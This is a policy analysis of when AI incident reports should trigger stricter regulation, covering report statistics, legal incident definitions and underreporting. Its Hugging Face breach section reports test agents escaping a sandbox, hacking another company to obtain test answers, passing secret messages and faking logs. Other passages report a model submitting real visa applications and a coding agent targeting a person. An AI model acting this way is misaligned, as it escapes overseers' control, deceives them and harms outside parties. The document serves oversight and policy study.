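# When incident reports should trigger stricter AI rules

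## What an escalation trigger is and what it must infer

An escalation trigger is a condition that a government sets in advance and that brings in stricter rules when events meet it. Triggers matter most under a light-touch regime, where the rules mostly require companies to disclose and report, and leave safety measures to the companies. Suppose a regulator running such a regime for AI received 4 reports of serious incidents last year and 8 this year, where a serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to serious harm. The regulator now has to decide whether to tighten the rules.

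If incident reports double, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or companies may have become more conscientious about reporting. When the counts are small, a rise such as 4 to 8 can also be due to chance. The regulator wants to know how often the technology does harm, but it cannot observe that directly and has to infer it from the reports.

### Light rules now, stricter rules later

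Governments have legitimate reasons to start with light rules. Skladany writes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that a legislature that acts too early may discourage discovery, while one that waits too long may face harm already under way and an industry rich enough to capture its future regulators. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) respond to the same problem in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, by recommending rules that produce evidence. One such rule is incident reporting, which they expect to be fairly cheap because a company bears the cost of a report only when something has gone wrong.

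A country that imports its AI has a further reason to keep its rules light. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that the country depends on systems built in the United States and should avoid rules that make them harder to get, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported him as saying that dealing with those risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Yet a government spokesperson had conceded in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Together, these statements amount to a policy of light rules now and perhaps stricter rules later, with whoever is in office deciding when to tighten them.

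Financial regulation suggests how this can go wrong. McDonnell's *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that financial rules should get stricter during booms, when investors pile up debt, but that American rules have tended to do the reverse. Congress passed many of its major financial statutes in the New Deal, after the crash, and the separation between commercial and investment banking eroded in good times. McDonnell attributes much of this to availability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to recent and striking events. Officials and voters forget the danger in quiet years and think of little else after a crisis, so the same bias leads to both delay and panic. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, by the legal scholar Roberta Romano, adds that laws passed in a crisis are based on poor information and are then very hard to revise.

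Evidence in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) weakens the claim that panic drives every financial law. The paper examines seven major American laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds that legislation followed not only crises but also close elections and a bank megamerger. This gives little support to relying on later discretion, however, because the paper also concludes that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will move Congress.

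An AI regulator could easily repeat the pattern. Politicians have little reason to work on new rules in a year with 4 reports, and one shocking case can lead to a hurried law written around it. With a trigger, people can argue about how much harm is too much at a calmer time, before they know who will lose by the answer. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, studied how American land and wildlife agencies use triggers, and they cite the legal scholar Holly Doremus for the point that such commitments let decisions "precede heated controversies".

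The drawback is that somebody has to choose the condition while knowing rather little. A badly chosen trigger can cause delay, since a minister or a company can always cite the uncrossed threshold as a reason to wait. Nie and Schultz describe a similar problem in wildlife law, where an animal population is often already in crisis by the time it crosses a legal threshold.

### The four parts of a trigger

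Nie and Schultz define a trigger as a commitment, negotiated beforehand, about what an agency will do if monitoring shows a particular result. It can be divided into four parts. The indicator is the quantity the regulator watches, such as the number of serious-incident reports in a calendar year. The threshold is the value that counts as too high, say 8. The decision rule specifies the period over which the two are compared, the checks required first, and whether a single crossing is enough. The consequence is what then changes, such as a new requirement that companies let outsiders test new models before release.

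One of Nie and Schultz's cases, the Tongass National Forest, has all four. The indicator was the timber harvest and the threshold was 100 million board feet. The decision rule required two consecutive years at that level, so one unusual year could not set off the trigger. The consequence was that planners would open more of the forest to timber projects, including some roadless areas, which shows that a trigger can also loosen protection. In a Wyoming gas field, a 15% fall in the mule deer population obliged the federal land agency to respond, but the agency could choose from a list of responses that included buying out leases and improving habitat. How firm a trigger is can matter in court. A judge approved a plan to protect salmon on two California river systems because its monitoring, triggers and remedies were legally enforceable.

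The AI trigger that comes closest to being fully specified is in a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models the industry and a regulator that tracks an incident rate, with thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 for low, medium and high responses. The possible responses range from voluntary commitments to sanctions. The decision rule also includes waiting periods. In one mode, the regulator must wait eight rounds between commissioned audits unless a critical incident occurs.

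*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that, besides incidents, a model's capabilities or the tasks a company uses it for could trigger a new assessment. It adds that criteria that track the real concern tend to depend on companies' own accounts, while mechanical criteria, such as the amount of computing power used, are easier to verify but may catch the wrong systems.

Britain lacks most of these parts. In November 2026, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting, defined risk thresholds, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. These three correspond closely to an indicator, a threshold and a consequence. A government without them has no escalation trigger, though it can still tighten its rules.

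### Neighbouring ideas

Under a reporting duty, such as the one California's SB 53 imposes on large AI developers, each event is assessed separately. If it meets a legal definition, it must be reported, but nothing else has to follow. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the actions that follow a report as a separate design choice, alongside others such as who reports and which incidents count. An escalation trigger is one way to decide what action should follow from many reports taken together.

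Enforcement against one firm depends on whether it broke an existing rule. It requires evidence about the firm's conduct, and it penalizes the firm without changing the rule. A trigger can fire even when every company has complied with every rule, which would suggest that the rules are too lax. If 5 of the regulator's 8 reports come from one careless company, the right response may be to take enforcement action against that company without changing the rules for everyone else.

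Companies also set their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies promise to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, whereas an incident trigger responds to harm that has already happened. Skladany objects to relying on these company promises because they do not bind every laboratory, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide what is sufficient.

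"Escalation" can also mean a decision about how to respond to particular events, which may leave the rules unchanged. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which examines when an incident, or a cluster of incidents with a shared cause, deserves international coordination. One of their conclusions also applies to triggers for stricter rules. They argue that where some harm is always present, the useful trigger is an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, and they know of no AI framework that yet works this way.

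### What a count of reports depends on

To spot an abnormal change in the rate of harm, a regulator has to get from reports to a rate. Three quantities stand in between. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, and hours, miles, conversations or doses can all serve as the unit. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reports them. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident that happened ever leads to a report. Multiplied together, they give the number of reports to expect:

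expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

In an invented case, people use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for 100 million hours a year. The agents cause 40 serious incidents, so the harm rate is 0.4 per million hours. One incident in ten leads to a report, so the regulator should expect 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 reports. Doubling the hours of use, the harm rate or the share of incidents reported would raise that to 8.

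| What changed | Exposure (million hours) | Harm rate (per million hours) | Incidents | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Use doubled | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Harm rate doubled | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Reporting doubled | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 20% | 8 |

A regulator sees the same increase in incident reports whether use of the technology, the rate of harm per hour of use, or the share of incidents reported has doubled. The technology has become more dangerous per hour of use only if the harm rate has doubled. If reporting has doubled, the regulator is seeing more of the harm that was already occurring, which is an improvement.

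Mixtures are more likely than any of these pure cases, and harder to interpret. If each factor rises by just 26%, the expected count doubles (1.26³ ≈ 2). If use triples while the harm rate falls by a third, the expected count also doubles, to 8 reports from 80 incidents, even though the technology has become considerably safer per hour of use.

Examining the reports more carefully can't solve this problem, because the count reveals only the product of the three factors. To learn about the harm rate, the regulator needs separate information about exposure and reporting, much of which companies hold. Gomez and colleagues point out that detailed data on how people use AI sit mainly with private developers, who also have the least incentive to report. The equation also simplifies the problem somewhat by assuming that all the year's reports have arrived and that each describes a different, genuine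 incident.

### Harm per use and total harm

The two rows of the table with 80 incidents raise the question of whether rules should become stricter when use doubles but the harm rate stays constant. Twice as many people get hurt, but the technology is as safe per hour as before. Statistics cannot settle this question because the answer depends on what the regulator is there to do.

Harm per use is the natural measure for judging the product. It shows whether newer systems are worse than older ones, or worse than the alternative, such as a person doing the same task. If a legislature chose light rules because it thought AI agents were reasonably safe, a rising harm rate directly undermines that reasoning.

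Total harm matters because victims and hospitals have to deal with each incident, whatever the rate. It also affects which safety measures are worth their cost. Suppose a testing requirement costs the industry a fixed sum each year and halves the harm rate. If it prevents 20 incidents at 100 million hours of use, it prevents 40 at 200 million hours for the same money. A requirement that was too expensive in the first year can therefore be good value later, even though the technology has not become worse. But the benefits of the agents have presumably grown with their use too, so a larger total is a poor argument for restricting use itself.

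A very low rate can still amount to a very large total. Gomez and colleagues cite a disclosure by OpenAI that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure does not establish that the chatbot caused any of these risk factors. Still, a regulator that looked only at the percentage might be less likely to act than one that looked only at the total.

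Whoever writes a trigger must choose between a raw count of reports, which tracks total harm if reporting stays steady, and a count divided by exposure, which tracks harm per use.

### Chance, false alarms and missed rises

Even if the hours, the harm rate and the reporting stay the same from year to year, the regulator will not receive exactly 4 reports every year. The expected count of 4 is an average over many such years, and the count in a single year can be higher or lower.

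The Poisson distribution describes that scatter. It applies when an event has a great many opportunities to happen, each with a tiny chance, and one occurrence does not affect the next. The agents fit reasonably well, with 100 million hours and a chance of 1 in 25 million that any given hour produces an incident that somebody reports. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing exactly k reports is

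$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of m, which is 2 when m is 4. Exactly 4 reports arrive in about one year in five. About 80% of years have between 2 and 6 reports, and about 2% have none. In roughly 5% of years, 8 or more arrive even though nothing has changed.

Even that 5% is probably an underestimate in practice. If one faulty software update causes several incidents at once, the incidents are not independent, and high counts become more common. The calculation also assumes that the true average is 4, which a regulator does not know from seeing 4 reports in one year.

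A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a trigger that fires although the harm rate has not risen. A missed rise is a harm rate that has risen without the trigger firing. Suppose that the trigger fires at 8 reports a year, and that the expected number starts at 4:

| What happened | Expected reports | Chance that the trigger fires | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5% | 5% (false alarm) |
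| Use doubled | 8 | 55% | 55% (false alarm) |
| Harm rate doubled | 8 | 55% | 45% (missed rise) |
| Harm rate doubled, reporting probability halved | 4 | 5% | 95% (missed rise) |

This is a poor trigger. It fires as readily for growing use as for growing danger, and it misses a real doubling of the harm rate almost half the time. If companies also become less forthcoming, it is nearly useless. A regulator that cares about total harm would mind the second row less, because the number of incidents really did double. A false alarm burdens companies needlessly and makes the next alarm easier to dismiss, while a missed rise leaves people exposed to a danger that the rules were not written for. A higher threshold would bring fewer false alarms but more missed rises, so the choice of threshold depends partly on which mistake does more harm.

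Chance matters less when there are more incidents to count. With an expected 100 reports a year, the standard deviation is 10, so a doubling by chance is practically impossible. Gomez and colleagues think too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to establish reliable baselines. How quickly the record grows depends partly on which events companies are legally required to report.

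## What counts as a reportable incident

A trigger based on reports can respond only to events that companies are legally required to report. In the invented example, AI agents cause 40 serious incidents a year and one in ten leads to a report, so the regulator should expect 4 reports. Suppose companies must report only incidents that cause physical injury, which are 10 of the 40. The regulator should then expect 1 report a year, and it will receive none in 37% of years. If the harm rate doubles, it should expect 2 reports, and it will still receive none in 14% of years. Dropping the injury requirement would raise the expected count again, even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

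### Who must report what

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties, for different companies. One, set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Springlex's annotated copy of the law, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that a company can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

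Article 73 probably requires few companies, if any, to report incidents yet. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk.

Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose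 model. The office will therefore receive incident reports about many of those systems too.

In the United States, three states have passed reporting laws with the same definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is in force. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

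- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
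- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Main high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
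| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
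| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary deadlines differ in length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours, which can begin as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois has the same rule, which leaves developers less time to investigate before the reporting period begins.

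The reports can be very short. California requires a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law keeps the reports out of public records, and the state's first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027.

### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 showed how much the state definition leaves out. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Agents built on the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Nobody appears to have told them to do this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

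Hugging Face detected the breach and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission, but they covered only 18 days in June and July and agreed not to assess how effectively OpenAI had responded. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

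On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the definition's category for deception could have applied.

SB 53 exempts deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception is narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception arguably doesn't cover the breach. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. After the hearing, METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which considerably strengthens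 the case that they engaged in deception.

The remaining question is whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury. But one could argue that the breach satisfies it, since the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. Either way, a company must make a difficult judgment about future risk before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply the information needed to make such judgments.

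The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a definition that would probably have covered the breach. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The legislature then repealed that version and adopted California's wording.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition doesn't mention break-ins, so a company relying on it alone would have to decide whether there had been, for instance, serious harm to property or an infringement of rights that EU law protects. The Code of Practice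 is clearer on this point because it names cybersecurity breaches.

In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such requirements might shield OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that they might also be necessary.

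OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, but a definition based on one incident can easily fail to cover the next one. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department said its systems were never compromised, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), so the episode would probably fall outside both OpenAI's proposed wording and the existing state definition.

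The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It had no process for receiving such disclosures, and a few days later it put a senior defence official in charge of designing one. Three federal agencies then published guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than the states use. Under that guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications seem to fit this definition, but the guidance is voluntary.

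### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined the same problem more systematically by testing a set of criteria on ten incidents. They drew the criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, and arranged them in a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

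An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. AI must have been a cause of the incident.
2. The incident must be within scope, which may exclude military uses.
3. Some events lead to immediate escalation even without confirmed harm. These are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.
4. The assessor groups the incident with earlier ones that share a root cause.
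5. The assessor identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a scale that runs up to 5, where 4 counts as severe.
6. Containing the incident may require international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country may affect others.
8. A near miss may reveal a failure that also affects other systems or countries.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
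| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Researchers found an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a person who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the bar for escalation, but of wider relevance |
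| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| A military used AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside scope |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |
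| A network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |

The results provide little evidence of how often such criteria would work in practice, because the team chose the incidents, applied its own framework to them, and had no independent assessors to compare its answers with. It is also hard to follow why the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated. Gomez and colleagues attribute this to their severity once grouped, but also write that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, so the outcome seems to have depended partly on the team's judgement. The exercise is more useful for showing where existing laws are likely to miss incidents, and the team used it to identify four design patterns that cause under-detection.

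Some reporting rules require confirmed harm even when the danger lies in what may happen next. A developer can notice that somebody has stolen a model's weights, but it usually can't see what the thief does with them. SB 53 nevertheless makes the theft reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury, though the definition in its whistleblower section also covers property damage. By contrast, international health rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

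Laws that assess incidents one at a time also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak of the Grok episode, users produced about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. SB 53 sets its catastrophic threshold for "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding up related cases.

Other thresholds are clearly worded but have practical problems. To apply the EU's category for infringements of fundamental rights, a developer would have to work out which obligations are relevant, what would infringe each one, and how an infringement would appear in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to apply, but they are so high that they exclude a lot of serious harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

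The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms, takes a middle course. It has separate thresholds for several aspects of an incident:

- It affects more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients.
- It lasts longer than 24 hours.
- It affects two or more EU countries.
- It costs more than €100,000.

Financial firms must also combine related incidents that share a root cause. DORA's financial threshold is roughly one ten-thousandth of California's, so a regulator using thresholds like DORA's would receive far more reports, and a trigger based on them would be more likely to detect a change. An AI law couldn't simply copy the numbers, though. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, 100,000 people is a tiny share of them, while 10% is tens of millions of people. A bank also knows when its payment system is down,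 whereas an AI developer may never learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended.

### Harm without a distinct event

The last of the four patterns is writing rules for separate events when the harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call such harms standing conditions. Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information. OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania describes one such condition. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations describes another. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the conversations had severe potential to disempower the user, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

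Such harm is always present but never occurs as a distinct incident, so neither its existence nor a single incident can serve as the trigger. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would first have to agree on standard categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. Companies would then have to monitor those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and regulators would set limits for sudden spikes, sustained increases, or harm above a certain level.

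This approach has a large statistical advantage where companies have enough data. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 1 million users each week and finds possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of them, or 700 people. The weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 26. If the true share rose to 0.08%, the expected count would be 800, almost four standard deviations above the baseline. A regulator could notice that increase within weeks, whereas a trigger based on 4 reports a year might miss a doubling of the rate.

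The comparison works only if the developer keeps identifying these signs in the same way. A more sensitive detection method could raise the figure from 0.07% to 0.08% without any change in users' health. A baseline can also make an unacceptable level of harm look normal, and if the regulator resets it each year, a harm that grows slowly may never look abnormal. This is a good reason to limit the level of harm as well as its growth.

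### Whether to include near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required companies to report near misses as of April 2026, although aviation, heavy industry and banking have precedents for such reporting. In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recommended that AI laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of the most serious cases. GovAI based its argument partly on the Hugging Face breach and similar episodes, which the public learned about from companies, researchers and government evaluators even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

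Counting near misses would also give the regulator more data on which to base a trigger. Suppose the agents in the invented example have ten near misses for every serious incident, or 400 a year, and companies report one in ten, so the regulator expects 40 near-miss reports a year. A trigger set at 60 reports would fire by chance in well under 1% of years, and in about 99% of years if near misses doubled. The trigger set at 8 serious-incident reports has a 5% chance of a false alarm and detects a doubling only 55% of the time. The advantage depends on near misses and serious incidents rising together, which nobody has established for AI.

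Regulators could receive more reports than they can review. If the law counted every time a safeguard stopped an agent from exceeding its instructions, and this happened once in 10,000 hours, the agents would have 10,000 near misses a year. Companies with automatic logs might report most of them, and the 4 reports of serious incidents would be easy to overlook. The federal guidance counts a near miss only if the event created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident, but "reasonably foreseeable" is open to wide interpretation.

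Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many kinds of event if each report takes little effort, and that it can reserve its most burdensome requirements for a narrow group of serious cases. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, and in some cases combine them into anonymized totals. GovAI would also test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, since a frank account of a near miss may otherwise be used as evidence against the company.

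This arrangement would suit a trigger well if the regulator counted near misses and serious incidents separately. If it added 40 near-miss reports to the 4 it already expected, the total would rise elevenfold in the year the law changed, and any trigger based on the total would fire immediately. The same problem arises whenever a legislature widens a definition. For the first year or two, the regulator should count reports under both the old and the new definition, so that it can tell whether a change in the number of reports comes from the new law or from a change in the harm.

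## Underreporting

Widening the legal definition of an incident requires companies to report more events, but they may still fail to do so. In the running example, nine in ten serious incidents go unreported, so the regulator underestimates the amount of harm. It can still see whether harm is growing if that share stays the same from year to year, but if the share changes, harm can seem to rise or fall when it hasn't.

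### Low reporting and changing reporting

If companies always report one serious incident in ten, an increase from 40 incidents to 80 still doubles the expected number of reports, from 4 to 8. The regulator could therefore tighten the rules when reports double, without knowing the true number of incidents. For a trigger set at 50 actual incidents, it would need to know how many reports that represents.

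Steady underreporting still makes the trigger less reliable, because random variation is proportionally larger when there are fewer reports. With a threshold of 8 reports, the trigger has a 5% chance of a false alarm and detects a doubling of the harm rate 55% of the time. If companies reported half of all incidents, the regulator should expect 20 reports, or 40 if the harm rate doubled. A threshold of 28 would then have the same 5% chance of a false alarm and detect the doubling about 98% of the time.

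Better logging or a larger compliance team can produce the same rise from 4 to 8 with no additional harm, if it leads companies to report one incident in five instead of one in ten. Gradual changes in reporting are harder to spot. If the probability of reporting an incident grew by 10% each year, the expected count would almost double in seven years with no additional harm.

### How much goes unreported

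Drug safety offers some of the best evidence on underreporting because researchers can compare reports of side effects with hospital records. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median underreporting rate was 94%. This figure comes from comparing voluntary reports with the reactions that hospitals and general practices found through monitoring, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker et al., 2022).

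Doctors can fail to report even the most severe reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and the national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of them. Some Australian studies cited by Aung and colleagues found much higher reporting rates for other severe reactions. The last column of the table shows how many incidents 4 reports would represent at each reporting rate.

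| Reactions studied | Share reported | Incidents implied by 4 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada (674 cases) | 4% | 100 |
| Median of 37 studies, 12 countries | 6% | 67 |
| Severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, Australia (222 cases) | 44% | 9 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian center (81 patients) | 72% | 6 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The study of antimicrobial drugs counted reports to the hospitals' own systems, which is an easier standard to meet than reporting to a national regulator. But the range is wide enough that an AI regulator can't just multiply its reports by 17 on the basis of the 94% figure.

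Doctors also report selectively. In one survey that Aung and colleagues describe, doctors were most likely to report a serious, previously unknown reaction to a new drug. Their most common reason for not reporting a reaction, given by 76% of them, was that it was already well known. If AI developers behave similarly, they may report a type of failure less often as they get used to it, even if it happens just as often.

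### How reporting changes over time

Publicity about a danger can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias, or stimulated reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several examples. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an alert about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown linked to drugs of that class rose sharply. Researchers in the Netherlands and Australia found that media coverage affected reports about antihistamines and a sleep medication.

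Their own study of 100 drugs suggests that such surges are the exception. For 43 of the drugs, they compared reporting after a real FDA alert with reporting after a sham alert, a date five quarters earlier when the FDA had announced nothing. In the short term, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and by at least 50% after 7 of each.

This evidence against notoriety bias is weaker than it first appears. The sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when reports may have been growing anyway. In a longer comparison limited to the side effects named in the alerts, the median change was a 59% rise after sham alerts and a 5% fall after real ones. Alerts may also have led doctors to prescribe the drugs less, so the count could stay steady even if each side effect became more likely to be reported. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc.,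 which analyzed FDA reports and presumably had an interest in their being reliable.

Lawsuits and new laws can affect reporting too. In *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, Brennan (2019) describes two FDA officials' warning that reports connected to lawsuits can make it harder to detect new dangers. In Germany, reports about attention-deficit drugs increased between 2017 and 2018, which *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes mainly to European rules that made companies pass on reports of non-serious reactions.

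An AI regulator could see a similar surge after an event like the Hugging Face breach, even if agents were behaving no worse. The regulator can partly check for this by looking at when the newly reported incidents happened. If many predate the publicity, people are probably reporting old harm that they had not reported before.

Reporting may also depend on how long a product has been on sale. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers increased until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then declined. He attributed the decline to mild reactions and found that reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years. Researchers now call the pattern the Weber effect and often cite it as a general rule, which is broader than Weber's own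 claim.

In *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for the pattern in 334,984 American reports about 62 drugs. Reports typically increased for about nine months after approval and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline, only 6 had one. But the study had no figures on how many people took each drug. If use keeps growing while reports stay level, reports per patient are falling, as one would expect if doctors were losing interest. However, the paper cites an FDA study that adjusted for use and still found no Weber effect.

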